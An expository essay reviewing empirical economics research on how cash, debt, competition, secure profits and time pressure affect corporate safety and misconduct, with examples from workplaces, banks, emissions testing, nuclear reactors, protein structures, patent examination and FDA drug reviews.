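Workplace injuries are common enough to give much larger samples. Cohn and Wardlaw combined injury records from 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for the years 2002 to 2009. An average of about 4 workers in 100 were injured each year. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher.

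Debt in earlier years predicted injuries but debt in later years did not, which suggests that the injuries were not causing the debt. The results were weaker for cash, which is closer to what most people mean by slack. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Perhaps companies with plenty of cash are better run or do less dangerous work.

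To better judge whether spare money affects safety, researchers looked for events that changed how much cash a company had without otherwise affecting the safety of its factories. In 2004, Congress allowed companies to bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%, which freed up money only for companies that had such profits. In the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008, companies with a lot of debt falling due had trouble replacing it, while those whose debts fell due later were less affected. When the price of oil rose from about $25 a barrel to over $130, oil companies had more money to spend on their other businesses.

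In each case they compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. To make the results comparable, they estimated the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in a company's cash flow, about 15% of its assets in this sample.

| Event | Workplaces affected | Estimated change in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Those of companies with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer with more cash | Less certain when the comparison is within one industry |
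| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those of companies with much debt falling due | 11.9% more with less cash | The two groups were already on different trends |
| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil companies | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 19 oil companies |

The events had smaller effects than the table suggests, because each changed cash flow by much less than one standard deviation. For example, injuries fell by about 2.4% after the tax holiday, and the 8.7% comes from scaling this up to a full standard deviation. The scaling assumes that a company would respond to a large windfall in proportion to a small one, which may not be true.

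None of the three tests is conclusive on its own. The workplaces in the crisis comparison already differed in several ways before the crisis, although the result mostly held when Cohn and Wardlaw matched them on one characteristic at a time. The evidence is also less consistent for serious injuries. But the three events affected largely different companies and the main estimates were all in the same direction, so unrelated flaws are unlikely to explain them all.

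These results mainly support the first explanation, that firms short of cash put off spending that would pay for itself later. Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that an extra injury costs a company $99,000 through higher wages for dangerous work, lost production and other expenses. The average company in that part of their study had assets of $3.6 billion, so it could easily pay for an injured worker, whereas Shavell's problem arises only when the damage exceeds what the firm owns.

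### Lenders, recalls and pollution

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found a similar pattern in harm to customers. Companies with more debt, or a greater risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more severe recalls. The study used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries, and differences in how much debt companies had to repay when the financial crisis began. Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger, because a careful company may recall a product that another would leave on sale. But if companies in financial trouble are more reluctant to announce recalls, the true effect of debt is larger than Kini and colleagues measured.

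Lenders can add to the pressure directly. Loan contracts usually contain covenants, promises such as keeping debt below a certain level, and if the company breaks one, the lender can demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety got worse after companies broke covenants, and attributes this to the cost-cutting that creditors demanded. Lenders gain little from safety improvements whose benefits come after the loan is due.

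Pollution is closer to a pure externality than workplace injuries are, since an injured worker can at least ask for higher wages or leave. In *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies* (2022), Qiping Xu and Taehyun Kim found that companies released more toxic chemicals from their American factories when they had trouble raising money. The effect was stronger where regulators were less strict. So more money does seem to reduce some harm to outsiders. But these companies also had legal reasons to control their pollution, and the prospect of a fine can make pollution control profitable, just as a machine guard can be.

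Although some studies find that debt is bad for safety, Cohn and Wardlaw discuss a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe in which companies with more debt had fewer violations of American workplace safety rules. The sample was small, and the study did not follow the same workplaces over time. It also measured violations found by inspectors rather than injuries, and a company can cut training substantially without breaking a rule. Still, debt might make some managers run their factories more carefully because they lack the money to cover mistakes.

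### Money that comes with a reason to hurry

Firms often receive extra money when safety precautions cost them the most. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When prices rose, the mines had more money, but injuries and safety violations increased substantially. Events that gave mines more cash without making their metal more valuable reduced injuries.

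Suppose a mine needs to stop a conveyor for a day to repair it. If a day's output normally brings in a profit of 10, the repair costs 10 plus parts and labour. If the price of metal doubles while the mine's costs stay the same, the day's profit might rise to 30. The mine can now afford the repair more easily, but it also loses three times as much profit by stopping. Charles and colleagues found that the temptation to delay generally outweighed the effect of having more money.

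This may also explain why studies of profitability give mixed results. A company can be profitable because it has cut its costs, because it has little competition, or because customers want more than it can produce. An hour of testing or maintenance means turning away an unusually profitable order only when demand exceeds what the company can produce. A company that receives a tax refund faces no such pressure. The tax holiday and the mining boom both gave companies more spare money, but they changed injuries in opposite directions.

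### Comfortable firms and desperate ones

Extra money seems to improve safety most when a company is short of cash. Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries responded more strongly to the tax holiday and to oil prices in companies with more debt. They also cite a 1997 study of airlines by Dionne and colleagues, which found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. Rose's contrast between small and large airlines also fits this pattern, although the reason may be that regulators watch the largest airlines more closely.

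In one version of the tax-holiday test, Cohn and Wardlaw matched each workplace with another in the same industry. Their estimates implied that the windfall reduced injuries only in companies whose debts were more than about 16% of their assets. In companies with less debt, the estimates implied that injuries rose compared with similar workplaces. A different statistical method gave a much less certain result, so these findings don't establish that windfalls make companies with little debt more dangerous, but there is little sign here that windfalls make them safer.

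We would expect this under both explanations for the effect of money. A company that can already borrow at 8% will buy the machine guard with or without a windfall. On Shavell's account, extra assets don't strengthen a company's incentive to avoid harm if it could already pay for the worst harm it could do. The case for giving firms more slack is therefore much stronger when they are close to failing than when they merely earn lower profits. A company may also have franchise value to lose, and the evidence on that comes mostly from banks.

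### Rare disasters

Most of these studies measure injuries, recalls and other harms that happen every year. A factory where several people get hurt each month has many chances to learn that its machines are dangerous, and it bears much of the cost itself. A company that might cause one disaster in a century has few chances to learn and would not bear much of the cost. Even the airline studies rely mainly on accidents that killed nobody, because the average airline in Rose's sample had a fatal accident only about once every six years.

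Shavell's problem is also much worse for rare disasters. Suppose the precaution still costs 3, but the accident would cause harm of 10,000, and the precaution cuts its chance from 0.1% to 0.05%. The precaution still prevents expected harm of 5, but under strict liability the firm now needs assets of 6,000, rather than 60, before it will pay for it. If the firm's assets grow from 60 to 600, the precaution's value to the firm rises from 0.03 to 0.3, which is still only a tenth of the cost. For the worst disasters, there may be no firm rich enough for liability alone to make the precaution worth buying.

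A company's wealth also doesn't necessarily reach the people who need to spend it. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on the company's decision, under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP had ample slack that year, with a profit of about $22 billion, but the refinery's managers still had to meet a budget.

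An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions. A company can reduce falls and cuts by giving workers better boots and gloves without making an explosion any less likely. If ordinary injuries fall after a company receives a windfall, it may have spent the money on protective gear rather than on equipment that prevents explosions.

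## Secure profits and having something to lose

A firm with no money to spare today can still have a lot to lose. If its owners expect years of good profits, they have reason to avoid a gamble that might close the firm, even one that pays better on average this year. Economists call the value of those future profits franchise value, and they have studied its effect most closely in banks, because a bank's owners can gamble with other people's money.

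### A bank that could gamble

Suppose a bank can make careful loans that earn its owners 4 this year for certain. It could instead make risky loans that earn them 10 half the time. The other half of the time, the bank cannot repay its depositors, so the government's deposit insurance covers the shortfall and the regulator closes the bank. The owners then get nothing but, much like the judgment-proof firms in the previous section, they don't have to cover the loss.

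The gamble earns the owners 5 on average, which is 1 more than careful lending. But it also has a one-in-two chance of costing them all their later profits. If V is what those later profits are worth to them today, they will lend carefully only if

1 ≤ 0.5 × V

so V must be at least 2. A bank that expects to earn 4 a year for a long time passes this test easily. A bank that expects a stronger rival to take its customers next year may fail it, although it earns the same 4 today.

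The owners don't need spare cash to be prudent. They could pay themselves the whole 4 every year and would still have the same reason to lend carefully.

Competition makes gambling more attractive in two ways. If rivals force the bank to pay depositors more interest, its future profits shrink, so it has less to lose. The extra interest also hurts a careful bank more than a gambling one, because a bank whose gamble fails never pays it. In the table below, the owners value each year's profit at 80% of the previous year's, which makes V four times the yearly profit from careful lending.

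| Extra interest to depositors | Profit from careful lending | Average profit from gambling | V needed for prudence | V the bank has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 | 4 |

In the last row the bank gambles, even though careful lending would still make a profit. A firm can therefore become reckless well before it is in financial trouble.

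The example simplifies a model from Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz's *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000). In their model, as competition for deposits intensifies, the interest rate on deposits rises until it nearly equals the return on careful lending. Franchise value then falls towards zero and every bank gambles.

In the model, banks may be unable to prevent this by restraining themselves. If they all pay depositors a modest rate and have just enough franchise value to stay prudent, one bank can offer slightly more, attract its rivals' depositors and gamble with the larger pool of money.

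Hellmann and colleagues therefore proposed a legal ceiling on deposit rates, which would guarantee each bank a margin. They argued that this could work better than relying only on rules that make owners put more of their own money into the bank, since such capital is expensive and reduces future profits. But banks can still compete in other ways under a ceiling. When the United States capped deposit rates in the 1960s and 1970s, banks opened extra branches and gave new customers toasters, which used up some of the profits the cap protected.

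### Market power and American banks

For about fifty years, American banks had a motive to take risks because deposit insurance charged them all the same rate, however risky their loans, but major problems began only in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, suggested that limits on competition had given banks future profits to protect, and that banks took more risk once those limits weakened.

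Keeley's 1988 version of the study used data on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. He judged market power by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their value in its accounts. Banks with more market power by this measure held more capital and paid less interest on large deposits the government did not insure. Those depositors could lose their money, so the fact that they accepted less interest suggests they thought these banks were safer.

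Good management could also explain both the high market values and the safety. The early 1980s brought a deep recession and very high interest rates as well as more competition, so we can't attribute all the failures to lost franchise value.

The same difficulty arises with financial crises that followed deregulation elsewhere. Hellmann and colleagues point out that before the East Asian crisis of 1997, governments had let in new competitors, allowed banks into riskier kinds of business and done little to strengthen supervision. Any of these could have led to more gambling. A bank that has lost its franchise value may want to gamble, but it can do so only if risky investments are available and regulators don't stop it.

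### The borrowers' side

The franchise-value argument assumes that the bank decides how risky its loans are. In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), Boyd and de Nicoló objected that borrowers also affect the risk, and that a bank with market power may lead them to take more of it by charging higher interest rates.

Suppose a business borrows 100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one is certain to bring in 120, while the risky one brings in 130 half the time and nothing otherwise. At 5% interest the business owes 105. The safe project leaves it 15 and the risky one leaves it 12.5 on average, so it chooses the safe project. At 15% interest it owes 115, and the safe project leaves it only 5 while the risky one leaves it 7.5 on average. The higher rate makes the risky project more attractive than the safe one because the business doesn't repay the loan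 if the risky project fails.

A bank that knew this would keep its loan rate just below 10%, where this business switches to the riskier project. But a real bank has many borrowers who switch at different rates, and it can't tell exactly what each will do. If it raises its rate, it earns more from most of them but pushes some into riskier projects. Competition that lowers loan rates could therefore make banks safer even though it also lowers their profits.

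Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, tested the two theories against each other using one sample of about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and another of banks in 134 non-industrialized countries from 1993 to 2004. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets (where a few banks hold most of the business) made larger profits but were closer to failure. The franchise-value argument predicts that these banks would be further from failure.

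The weak point is the use of concentration to measure competition. When American states removed barriers to competition between banks, concentration rose, probably because stronger banks took over weaker ones. A market with four banks that fear new entrants can be more competitive than one with ten banks that have divided up the customers. Risk can also cause concentration, because bank failures leave fewer banks in the market.

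*Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010) points out that the argument about borrowers also leaves out the interest a bank earns on loans that are repaid. Lower rates may mean fewer defaults, but they also reduce this income, which the bank needs to cover its losses. Suppose a bank makes 100 loans of 1 each and pays its depositors 2 in interest. If it charges 9% and 5 borrowers default completely, it earns 8.55 from the rest and has 1.55 left after losses and interest. If it charges 5% and only 3 default, it earns 4.85 and ends up with an overall loss of 0.15.

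Theory alone therefore can't settle whether competition makes banks riskier. That depends on how strongly borrowers respond to interest rates, how much income banks lose, and how much their expected future profits were worth beforehand.

### When outside banks could enter

For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states. States began to lift these restrictions in 1982, but each admitted banks from different states in different years, until a federal law ended the remaining restrictions in 1995. California, for example, admitted banks from Arizona and five other states in 1987 and banks from Nevada in 1989.

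Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, used the slow and disorderly process by which states admitted each other's banks to study 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. They assumed that a bank faces more competition from newcomers whose home state is close. When California admitted Arizona's banks, for example, banks in southern California should have faced more new competition than those in the north. This let them compare banks in the same state and year, so a statewide recession or change in state law could not explain differences between those banks.

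They measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. They estimated that this volatility was 48% higher when a bank faced strong competition (the 75th percentile of their competition measure) than when the same bank faced weak competition (the 25th percentile). They found a similar increase in shareholders' losses on a bank's worst days.

Competition also reduced the banks' profits and franchise values, as the theory predicts. Banks earned more of their income outside ordinary lending and lent more often to new customers, whom they knew less well. The published version of *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* also reports that the banks lent to riskier firms. That counts against the idea that competition made these banks safer by improving their borrowers.

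Share prices measure care only indirectly, however. Opening a border also made takeovers easier, and rumours of a takeover can make a bank's share price jump without any change in its loans. This objection applies less to the worst-day losses, because takeover rumours usually push prices up.

The result also depends on the detailed comparison within states. When Jiang and colleagues looked only at whether a state had admitted any outside banks, or at how concentrated its banking was, they found no clear effect on risk. They infer that cruder measures miss the effect because so much else differs between states. That is plausible, but it means the strongest evidence depends on a fairly elaborate measure of competition.

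The study makes it more likely than not that new competition made American banks take more risk in this period. It doesn't show how much of the change came from having less to lose, because the banks' current profits fell along with their franchise values, which also left them less money to spend on being careful. Earlier work by the same three economists found that competition led banks to manipulate their accounts less, so it did not make every kind of conduct worse.

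### When customers want the wrong thing

Banks can gamble with other people's money more easily than most firms can. The economist Andrei Shleifer made a broader argument in "Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?" (2004). If a firm cuts its costs by employing children or bribing officials, its competitors may have to do the same to match its prices, even if their owners are no greedier than anyone else. Shleifer also thought that competition makes countries richer and that richer people are more willing to pay for ethical conduct, so he did not conclude that societies should restrict competition.

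*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studies a market in which many customers prefer a firm that breaks the rules. New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test, which private garages carry out. Drivers want a pass, and a garage that gives them one may win repair work worth thousands of dollars. A dirty engine mostly harms people other than the driver.

The study covered 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 garages and similar businesses. Businesses with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and each additional competitor increased leniency up to about the sixth. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

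Bennett and colleagues found that differences between vehicles, such as garages in crowded areas testing cleaner cars, were unlikely to explain the results. Competition also had a larger effect on cars whose tests were easier to cheat. Cars built before 1996 took a tailpipe test, which a mechanic could rig by temporarily adjusting the car or testing a cleaner one in its place. Newer cars had computers that recorded faults, which made cheating harder. This pattern would be odd if crowded areas merely had cleaner cars.

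When facing competition, new garages were more lenient than established ones. This fits the idea that firms with little to lose take more risks, since a new garage has few regular customers and may not survive anyway. But a new garage also needs to attract customers more, and it could not do so by charging less because New York set the price of the test. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave were less likely to become lenient when they faced competition.

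In a theoretical model by Thanassoulis, however, a market with many small firms is not prone to misconduct if the firms respond to new rivals by specializing. For example, a garage known for restoring old sports cars has less reason to worry about nearby competitors. Emissions tests are nearly the same everywhere, so leniency is one of the few ways garages can compete for that business.

### Competition in the laboratory

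Competition might also change how people behave even when their livelihoods don't depend on winning. Economists have long disagreed about this. Adam Smith thought markets had a civilizing influence, whereas Karl Marx and Thorstein Veblen expected them to encourage dishonesty. In one well-known experiment, people were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they traded in a market than when they decided alone, but later experiments gave mixed results.

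Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, had 45 research teams each design an experiment to test whether competition affects how morally people act. About half of the experiments measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured generosity to charities or other participants. The organizers then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments, and in each one some people faced competition and others did not.

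On average, competition made moral behaviour slightly worse, by 0.085 standard deviations. If such behaviour followed a bell curve, the typical person under competition would behave better than about 47% of the people not facing it, instead of 50%. Plausible values for the effect ranged from close to zero to nearly twice this estimate.

The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. The estimated spread in the true effects was about 0.185 standard deviations, twice the average effect. If those effects followed a bell curve, competition would have improved behaviour in roughly a third of the designs. Competition had no clear effect in the half of the designs that other teams had rated most highly.

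These experiments give little support to the idea that competition generally corrupts people. But they provide little evidence about firms with something to lose, because the participants had no future profits at stake and no rival could put them out of business. The New York garages faced both risks every week. Competition may affect how people behave mainly by changing what they stand to gain or lose, and only slightly by changing their state of mind.

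### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Nuclear power seems like an industry where secure profits would clearly help safety. Before the late 1990s, most American reactors belonged to utilities with local monopolies, and state regulators set electricity prices to cover each utility's costs plus a fair return. Then many states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold or transferred about half the country's reactors to companies whose income depended on the market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits.

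Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those that stayed with regulated utilities. The two groups had similar safety records before the transfers. Hausman's 2013 version of the study gives these estimates of what happened afterwards:

| Measure | Estimated change after transfer |
|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | 17% fewer |
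| Fires | 46% fewer |
| Serious enforcement action by the federal safety regulator | 35% less |
| Total radiation exposure of workers | 25% lower |
| Average radiation exposure per worker | 18% lower |

The first three estimates are imprecise, though they make even a moderate increase in these events unlikely. The reactors also produced more electricity after the transfers, so there was more time for something to go wrong. Per unit of electricity, the improvement was larger, and the evidence of improvement in unplanned shutdowns and enforcement action was stronger.

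The likely reason is that an unsafe reactor often stops earning money. A reactor is very expensive to build but cheap to run. Hausman cites running costs of about 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for reactors, against 4.05 cents for fossil-fuel steam plants. When the more expensive plants set the market price, a reactor makes a large profit on every hour of operation. At a price of 4.05 cents, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would lose about $450,000 each day it was shut down.

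When a regulated utility's reactor stopped, the utility produced electricity at a more expensive plant, and regulators often let it pass much of the extra cost on to its customers. Its profits were secure partly because they did not depend much on keeping the reactor running. The new owners had less secure profits but bore more of the cost of a shutdown.

When metal prices rose, the mines in the previous section also lost more money by stopping work, yet their injuries increased. This is probably because a mine can often keep operating after an injury, whereas a serious fault in a reactor triggers a shutdown, and the federal regulator can keep the reactor closed until the owner fixes it. Postponing repairs saved mines money but exposed reactor owners to much larger losses.

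This reasoning applies best to faults that stop the plant. Some maintenance also requires a shutdown, so an owner might put it off to keep earning, especially if the fault would otherwise go unnoticed. The law also limits how much owners must pay if a reactor harms the public. They must carry insurance and contribute to an industry fund, but the federal government covers claims beyond that. Hausman could not measure the risk of a meltdown directly because meltdowns are rare.

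The improvement itself is also disputed. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns with corrections to the data and methods, and found a much smaller and less certain effect. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer clear. Hausman published a reply the same year. The evidence that competition did not make these reactors noticeably less safe is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them safer.

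All the reactors also stayed under the same federal safety rules, so we can't infer from these results how competing owners would have behaved without inspectors. The record of airlines after deregulation has the same limitation.

### What the firm expects to lose

Secure profits should make a firm more careful only if carelessness puts those profits at risk. The regulated utilities had secure profits but lost little when a reactor stopped. An established garage in New York may expect years of repair work, but it is more likely to lose that work by failing a regular customer's car than by passing it. If inspectors rarely catch cheating, having more to lose could even make the garage more lenient.

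Rescues weaken the incentive in a similar way. Suppose the owners of the bank in the earlier example expect the government to save them three times out of four when the gamble fails. They then have only a one-in-eight chance of losing their future profits if they gamble, so V must be at least 8 before they choose careful lending. If they are certain of a rescue, no amount of future profit will make them careful.

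The managers must also recognize the danger. If they believe the gamble fails only one time in ten, they expect it to earn 9 on average, which is 5 more than careful lending. They will avoid it only if V is at least 50, although the true odds haven't changed. Overconfident managers can therefore gamble away a very valuable firm without thinking they are gambling.

Franchise value also gives a firm no reason to prevent harms that never affect the firm itself, such as illnesses that appear only after it has closed.

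Sometimes one firm's failure threatens the profits of the whole industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators realized that another accident at any plant could close every plant. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects reactors and spreads good practice. Each company had a selfish reason to care about its competitors' safety, but only if the public would blame all of them for one company's accident.

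The managers who decide how much risk to take may not own the future profits. A manager who receives a share of this year's profit and retires in December gains from a successful gamble and loses nothing if the bank closes in January. Other managers may be cautious because they prefer a quiet life, so caution at a protected firm doesn't prove that franchise value caused it.

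## Spare time and capacity in science, public offices and hospitals

A firm with plenty of cash and secure profits can still make dangerous mistakes if its staff are too busy to check their work. Spending money on more staff is slow to help, because a new employee may need months of training, which takes experienced colleagues away from their own work. A firm also can't save spare time the way it saves cash. If a nurse has a quiet hour on Monday, the hospital can't use it on Friday when the ward is full.

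### Why the last spare hour matters most

Suppose a clerk checks applications that arrive at random and take her 10 minutes each on average. If she is busy 80% of the time, she could handle nearly a fifth more work, but applicants would then wait almost five times as long.

To see why, let u be the share of time she is busy, and let W be the average wait before she starts on a new application, counted in units of 10 minutes. Each application spends W + 1 units in the office, including the one in which she checks it, and u new applications arrive per unit. So on average there are u(W + 1) applications in the office at any moment. A new arrival has to wait for all of them, which means that

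W = u(W + 1), and therefore W = u / (1 − u)

At 80% this ratio is 4, and at 95% it is 19.

| Share of time busy | W | Average wait | Average wait if she skips a one-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 40 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 90 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 190 minutes | 53 minutes |

The last column suggests how a shortage of capacity could make people less careful as well as slower. When the clerk is busy half the time, skipping the check saves each applicant about three minutes. When she is busy 95% of the time, skipping it saves each applicant more than two hours, so she has a much stronger reason to drop the check even though it is just as useful.

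The formula assumes a single clerk, random arrivals, and applications that vary so much in length that one already under way still needs another 10 minutes on average. If an application arrived exactly every 10 minutes and took exactly 10 minutes, nobody would wait, even though the clerk was always busy. Waits are also shorter when clerks share a queue. With two clerks, each busy 95% of the time, people wait about 9 units instead of 19. The right amount of spare capacity therefore depends on the organization, and a large office with predictable work can safely run closer to full capacity than a small emergency ward.

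### Racing to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shape of proteins, usually by growing a crystal of the protein, firing X-rays at it and building a model that fits the resulting pattern. They can often improve the result by growing a better crystal or refining the model for longer, but a rival may publish first in the meantime. Hill and Stein found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) that teams that lose such a race receive 21% fewer citations.

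Suppose another month of work would increase a paper's citations by 5%. If a rival is definitely working on the same protein and has a 30% chance of finishing that month, waiting reduces citations by an average of 6.3% (30% of 21%), so publishing now is better. If there is only a 50% chance that the rival exists, the average loss is about 3.2%, and the extra month is worthwhile. Important proteins attract more rivals, so scientists have more reason to rush their work on them.

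In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested this prediction on 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where most journals require scientists to deposit their results. They measured quality by how much detail the X-ray data show, how well the model predicts data that the scientist set aside, and how often the protein chain bends at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks all three, so scientists can't exaggerate them.

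Competition was harder to measure. Hill and Stein counted a race when a second team deposited the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public. They also predicted how many citations each protein would attract, using only what scientists could have known beforehand, such as which organism it came from and how many papers had discussed it. They call this prediction the protein's potential.

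For ordinary university and company scientists, high-potential proteins (the 90th percentile) were about 60% more likely to involve a race than low-potential ones (the 10th percentile). Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality followed a bell curve, the typical high-potential structure would be better than only about a quarter of the low-potential ones.

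Any extra difficulty in working on important proteins seems to explain little of the gap. Taking account of the proteins' size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced it by only about a tenth. The gap also remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, so a tendency for careless scientists to choose important proteins can't explain all of it.

The best comparison is with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to map as wide a variety of proteins as possible. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, against more than four-fifths for other scientists, so they have less reason to fear being beaten to publication. Their high-potential structures were also worse than their low-potential ones, but only by about 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for the other scientists in the same analysis. Both groups did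 work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, but the other scientists fell further behind as the proteins became more important.

Hill and Stein therefore attribute about 0.4 standard deviations to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate because the structural genomics groups may also care a little about being first. However, these groups also worked on smaller proteins and listed about eight scientists per structure instead of five, so they may have had more staff as well as less pressure to be first.

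The direct evidence on races is weaker, because structures that turned out to be in a race were hardly any worse than the rest. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, whether or not those rivals turn up. That is reasonable, but it means the result rests on indirect signs of competition, such as whether a protein is human. Drug companies are more interested in human proteins, which were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Hill and Stein estimate that the extra competition lowered the quality of these proteins' structures by about 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate holds only if the structures aren't worse for some other reason. Complexity is unlikely to be that reason, since human proteins were, if anything, slightly less complex.

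Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists from several fields, in which they randomly varied how much competition a project seemed to face. Scientists who expected more competition reported working faster and making fewer quality checks. Random assignment rules out differences between projects as the explanation, though survey answers may not match what scientists do in the laboratory.

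Other scientists eventually replaced most of the poor structures with better ones, so the lasting harm was mainly the cost of doing the work twice. Replacing a structure usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these replacements have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, and that the first teams could have slowed down for less money.

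### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Patent examiners don't race rivals to decide on an application, but their time is limited. In the United States, they are allowed an average of about 19 hours per application. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent unless the examiner can find and explain a reason to reject it, such as a nearly identical earlier invention. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason is therefore supposed to grant the patent.

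The patent office gives examiners fewer hours as they rise through the grades because it assumes experience makes them quicker. Each promotion cuts the allowance by roughly 10% to 15%, and examiners in the top grade get about half as long as beginners. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they scrutinized applications less and granted more of them after being promoted.

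The study drew on 1.4 million applications. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), examiners near the top of the scale had a grant rate 29% higher than those near the bottom, and Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. That estimate assumes that senior examiners given their old hours back would behave much as they did when they were junior. But some might have lost the habit of searching thoroughly, or might use the time to write longer reports.

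Promotion also changes more than an examiner's time allowance. Senior examiners can approve patents with less supervision, which might make them more lenient. They are also more experienced. Written Description (2014), a blog on patent scholarship, cites earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat, who found that experienced examiners grant more patents, and not only because stricter examiners resign. Frakes and Wasserman accounted for how long each examiner had worked at the office, which makes experience a less likely explanation. The effect of hours is harder to separate from the effect of supervision, because both tend to change with an examiner's grade.

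### Drugs that reach a deadline

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. That year Congress let it collect fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency promised to finish 90% of reviews by a deadline. The deadline for most drugs was 12 months, and Congress shortened it to 10 in 1997. Drugs that promised a major advance had a six-month deadline. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

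In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved shortly before its review deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. By their original figures, 14% of these drugs and 3% of others were later withdrawn by the agency or received a "black box", its most serious warning label.

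The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that Douglas Throckmorton, one of the agency's deputy directors, also said most new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. This seems to conflict with Carpenter's data, in which fewer than a third of approvals came in the last two months. Part of the disagreement may be about which deadline counts, because the FDA sets a new one when a company resubmits a drug that the agency did not approve the first time.

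Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reported his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others, or only about 13 and 11 drugs. Moving five of the 13 to the other group would have changed the rates to roughly 10% and 7%, so the dispute over individual drugs mattered a great deal.

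Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the question again using 337 drugs. They first showed that the deadlines changed when the agency acted. An urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Nothing similar happened before the deadlines existed.

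Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The second figure is rough because very few drugs are ever withdrawn.

The extra safety problems near the deadline probably don't arise just because reviewers approve the obviously safe drugs early and are still arguing over the doubtful ones when the deadline arrives. If that were the reason, the drugs approved after the deadline, which were in the comparison group, should have been the most doubtful of all. Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, and still found more safety problems in the near-deadline drugs.

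Hurrying at the end of a review seems to matter more than the review's total length. A drug approved in the seventh month has had less review than one approved in the tenth, yet the tenth-month drug is in the group with more problems. Carpenter and colleagues suspect, from the records of the agency's advisory committees, that reviewers under a deadline cut short the last stage, when they decide what warnings a drug should carry and how to manage its risks. A reviewer who finishes early can presumably do this properly.

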